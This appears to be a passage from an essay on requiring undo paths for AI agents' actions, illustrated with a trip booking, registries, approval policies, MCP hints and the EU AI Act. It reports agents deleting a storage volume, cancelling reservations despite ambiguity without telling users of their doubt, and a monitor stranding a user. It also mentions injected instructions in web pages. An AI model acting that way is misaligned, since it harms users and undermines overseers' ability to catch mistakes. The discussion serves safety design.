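To apply any version of the rule, a reviewer needs the list of tool calls and, for each step, its class, its compensation, the permission and time the compensation requires, the residue it is expected to leave, and who has tested it. A declaration for the trip might look like this.

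| | Flight | Hotel | Car | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Compensable | Compensable, with residue | Compensable | Irreversible |
| Compensation | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel | None; a correction at best |
| Permission needed | Cancel this booking | Cancel this booking | Cancel this booking | Write to the same three people |
| Time needed | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Deadline | Friday, 12:00 | Thursday, 18:00 | Pick-up | Before the colleagues act on the email |
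| Expected residue | Two entries on the card statement | 50-dollar fee and two entries | Two entries on the card statement | Three people have read the original |
| Tested by | Travel office, last month | Travel office, last month | Nobody | Travel office, last month |

The reviewer can see immediately that nobody has ever cancelled a car booking through this program. The travel office could fix that by making one test booking and cancelling it.

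The registry that Waghmare and Sufi built is the closest existing model. Each entry gives a tool's class, the reason for it and the supporting evidence, and can also name a compensation and the time limit for using it. They suggest a policy for each of five classes:

| Class | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act alone |
| Restorable | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
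| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act on its own authority |

A tool's class can depend on a saved copy, in which case the system has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent calls the tool. If it can't, the tool goes back to its stricter class. In four tests where the copy was unavailable, the system withheld the edit each time. The software checks only the confirmation, so whoever runs the agent still has to make the copy and ensure that it is complete.

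A test record should also describe the conditions of the test. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to undo a Git commit, which moves back by one commit. It worked when the agent's commit was the latest, except during an unfinished merge. When a colleague had committed afterwards, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place. Even closing a browser tab has no fixed reversibility class, because reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

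It also helps to declare what the agent must leave alone. In the system by Yang and colleagues, a user who postpones a meeting can mark a settled flight booking as protected, and a separate checker looks at the screen afterwards to confirm that the booking hasn't changed. In the trip, a protected item might be a colleague's room at the same hotel, which a careless cancellation could also cancel. An undo should also be tested before it is trusted. In their tests, the system restored the earlier state in only four of the six trials that called for it, although the two agents it was compared with never did so in eight.

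### Why one check is not enough

A plan can pass the check on Thursday morning and fail it on Thursday evening although the agent has done nothing in between. Suppose the hotel keeps the full 300 dollars if the cancellation reaches it after 18:00. If the program cancels in reverse order, starting from step j at time t, it finishes compensating for step i at

t + τⱼ + τⱼ₋₁ + … + τᵢ

where each τ is the time one compensation takes. This has to be no later than the deadline dᵢ, for every step i that the program may have to undo.

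After all three bookings, the program would cancel the car first (10 minutes) and then the hotel (20 minutes), so it has to start by 17:30. If it cancels the hotel first, it can wait until 17:40. After 17:40, it cannot reliably keep the loss to 50 dollars, and the plan no longer meets the moderate version.

The program should therefore repeat the check before each step and set an alarm for shortly before the first undo path closes. If the car company still hasn't answered at 17:30, the program can cancel everything or ask the traveller whether to risk 300 dollars. Asking takes time, so the approval may be out of date when it arrives. If the program requests approval at 17:00 and receives it at 19:00, the traveller has approved a 50-dollar risk that no longer applies.

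Deadlines are one reason to check again, but a backup may also expire, an administrator may withdraw the permission to cancel, or another company may change its booking system after the last test. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and which the designer knows before the agent starts. The ratio is useful for comparing plans, but it doesn't show when an undo path closes. The trip uses the same tools at 17:00 and at 19:00, but the traveller can get 250 dollars back from the hotel only at 17:00.

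### The case for the rule

A wrong answer in a chat does little harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in a long task, an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. If an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, later steps build on it. If every step has an undo path, somebody who finds at step six that the assumption was wrong can still go back and take another route.

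Reviewers can also apply the rule without predicting which step the model will get wrong. They are bad at foreseeing that an agent will mistake one storage volume for another, but they can find out whether anyone has a tested way to restore a deleted volume. At PocketOS nobody had one, so a runtime that enforced any of the three versions of the rule would have blocked the deletion, or at least made the agent ask.

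Canonaco and colleagues would decide how much an agent may do alone based on whether its actions can be reliably undone at a limited cost. If they can, the agent can go ahead. If undoing them is uncertain or has no cost limit, the agent should ask a human. People can then focus on the few steps where a mistake would last.

The benefit in practice is less certain. Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on recorded runs and local files, and they say these tests don't show that the classes reduce harm in real use. Requiring an undo path is probably worth the effort for an agent with access to a production database. For an agent that drafts text in a private folder, keeping old versions of the files gives nearly the same benefit without any review.

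### When stopping causes the loss

Requiring an undo path for every step can make stopping look safe when it isn't. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant agent that is renting a flat for its user. It pays a holding deposit, which takes the flat off the market and which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user has agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the task. The data is safe, but the user has lost the deposit and the flat. A human applicant could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the intrusion.

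A check before the payment would have shown that there was no way to get the deposit back. But it might also have kept the user from renting anything, because agencies usually take the deposit before they check an applicant's documents. The payment can't come last, so even the permissive version rejects the plan. The plan can pass the moderate version if the user declares that they accept losing the deposit, up to a stated amount. Many people would take that risk for a good flat, and the rule at least makes them aware of it before they pay.

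The rule also applies to the monitor's decision to stop, since stopping is itself a step and should leave an acceptable state. Bhatia and Neuman argue that where no undo exists, the system should show the user what it has completed, what it can undo and what the user would lose, and then let the user choose before it ends the task. They admit that the user may be asleep or offline at that point, so the plan should include a default. For example, the agent could withhold the documents and ask the agency for another day.

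### Whether cheap recovery makes developers careless

Bhatia and Neuman also worry that undoing can work too well. If a failed booking costs the developer nothing, a developer who wants fewer interruptions may let the agent act on a weaker guess about what the user meant. The developer gets a smoother product while somebody else pays for the extra cancellations. Economists call this moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman present it as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agent systems, and note that researchers still dispute a similar claim about seat belts and reckless driving.

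*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents received requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. The search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two, so a careful agent would look at the other one or ask. When the researchers made the action reversible and gave 13 agents a tool to restore the reservation, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

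This result comes from a single test on older models, and it isn't evidence about developers. The test didn't include the newest Claude and GPT models, which always opened the second reservation and never went ahead in the ordinary version of the task. Still, it shows that an undo tool can remove an agent's reason to hesitate without giving the user a chance to object. The undo is of little use to a customer who doesn't know the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight.

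Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback should count against the agent that made it necessary, even if it left no lasting effects, much as airlines record near misses. A reviewer could then see, for example, that an agent cancels a third of its bookings, and tighten the checks before the next plan.

### Approvals that nobody reads

The permissive version relies on a person reading each approval request. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people learn to dismiss browser warnings when they see too many. Users likewise learn to approve an agent's requests without reading them if it asks too often.

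Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different policies would have interrupted recorded agent runs. They used 1,209 harmless runs and 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| The system asks about | Requests in the harmless runs | Attack actions it would have asked about, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| All actions that write something | 1,895 | 18 |
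| Compensable or worse actions, and possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

The last policy asks a person about 1.6 times per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interruption. The policy's entire advantage over the second one comes from treating web requests as possible leaks, which adds few interruptions. Asking only about severe actions would have cut the requests to a person by over 40 percent but missed most of the attacks. Nobody answered these requests, so the figures show when a person would have had a chance to stop an attack, not how often they would have stopped it.

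A loss budget would reduce the number of approval requests. In the replay, every compensable action triggered a request, but a traveller who has already accepted a loss of 50 dollars doesn't need to approve each booking within that limit. Approving a plan once, with its irreversible steps listed first, also takes less attention than approving 20 calls one by one. Approval works only if the request includes the relevant facts. A prompt such as "Allow send_email?" omits the recipient and the fact that the email can't be recalled.

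### Permission to undo is permission to destroy

To undo a hotel booking, the trip agent needs permission to cancel bookings. If the model makes a mistake, or an attacker plants an instruction in a web page it reads, it can use the same permission to cancel bookings that nobody wanted to cancel. Requiring every agent to have an undo for every step could spread such permissions widely. For example, an agent that creates a database table would also need permission to delete tables.

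The permission can be much narrower than "cancel bookings". It can cover one confirmation number, work once and expire at the cancellation deadline. A separate recovery program can hold it, so that the agent can request a cancellation but not carry one out. Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching the compensation to the permission for the original action, so that an agent at another company receives both together. They note that the main formats for such permissions have no place for a compensation yet. Many services don't offer narrow permissions, and a designer may then reasonably decide that it is safer to leave the undo to a person than to give the agent a powerful credential.

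An undo can be irreversible too. If the program cancels the last room on a busy weekend, it may not be able to book the room again at that price, or at all. The moderate version allows this because it only requires the undo path to end in an acceptable state, where the program can stop. But the program should be sure that the trip has failed before it cancels, and a cancellation outside a failed plan should get the same review as any other irreversible step.

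### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Suppose a company has three copies of an archive, and an agent plans to delete them one by one to free up space. When the plan begins, each deletion is correctly labeled "restorable from another copy". The agent can safely delete the first two copies, because it can restore them from the third. But if somebody then approves the third deletion because of its label, the company loses the archive.

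Information can leak in a similar way. Suppose an agent reads a confidential client list, which changes nothing. It then writes a summary to a shared folder and later makes the folder public. It can delete the summary and make the folder private again, but a stranger may already have copied the summary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that ordinary access controls miss such sequences because they evaluate each request separately. The system should check the whole planned sequence before running any of it, and record what the agent has already read.

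The moderate version catches the third deletion if the reviewer applies it to the state after each step and not to the tool's label. To catch the leak, the description of that state must also include who could know what. Even then, the check covers only one plan, so if two agents with separate plans each delete one of the last two copies, both plans can pass. Preventing that requires a shared record of the copies in which each agent reserves the one it relies on, much as Zhu and Wang's agents reserve part of a common budget.

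### What standards and law require

The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for an undo path. Two of its four optional hints about a tool's behaviour are easily mistaken for statements about reversibility, but neither shows whether the agent can undo a call. In the protocol's schema, a tool is "destructive" if it may do more than add things, and "idempotent" if repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect.

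| Action | Destructive | Idempotent | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | No | No | No |
| Move a file to the recycle bin | Yes | Yes | Yes, until somebody empties the bin |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Book a hotel room, without an idempotency key | No | No | Yes, for a fee |

The idempotent hint is still useful after a timeout, because it indicates whether the agent can safely repeat the call. If a tool has no hints, the protocol's defaults classify it as destructive and unsafe to call again.

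Waghmare and Sufi used the hints to sort 481 tools into their own five classes, and 118 tools ended up in a different class from the one in their registry. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the hints would have acted without the approval the registry called for, and for 41 it would have asked for approval unnecessarily. The registry's ratings are drafts, so some of these disagreements may come from errors in the registry. But the hints can't express "compensable", so every compensable tool in the comparison ended up in another class.

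A server can also give false hints. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a tool labelled read-only could still delete files, and advises developers to use network controls or isolated environments when they need a guarantee. Many servers provide no hints, and when the post was published in March, no client displayed them in its approval requests. Developers can already publish undo information in a field for custom data, but standard clients won't read it.

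The European Union's AI Act covers reversal in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output". Those people must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Both duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

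The article doesn't define a safe state or require a tested undo for each step. Its wording about a safe halt resembles the moderate version, since a system that stops halfway through a plan should stop somewhere tolerable. Reversing an output may achieve less than it seems to. An employer can withdraw an automated rejection, but if somebody else has taken the job, the applicant still doesn't have it. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which is the same problem as approval requests that nobody reads.

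A trip-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. The duties aren't in force yet even for the systems they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they apply from August 2, 2028.
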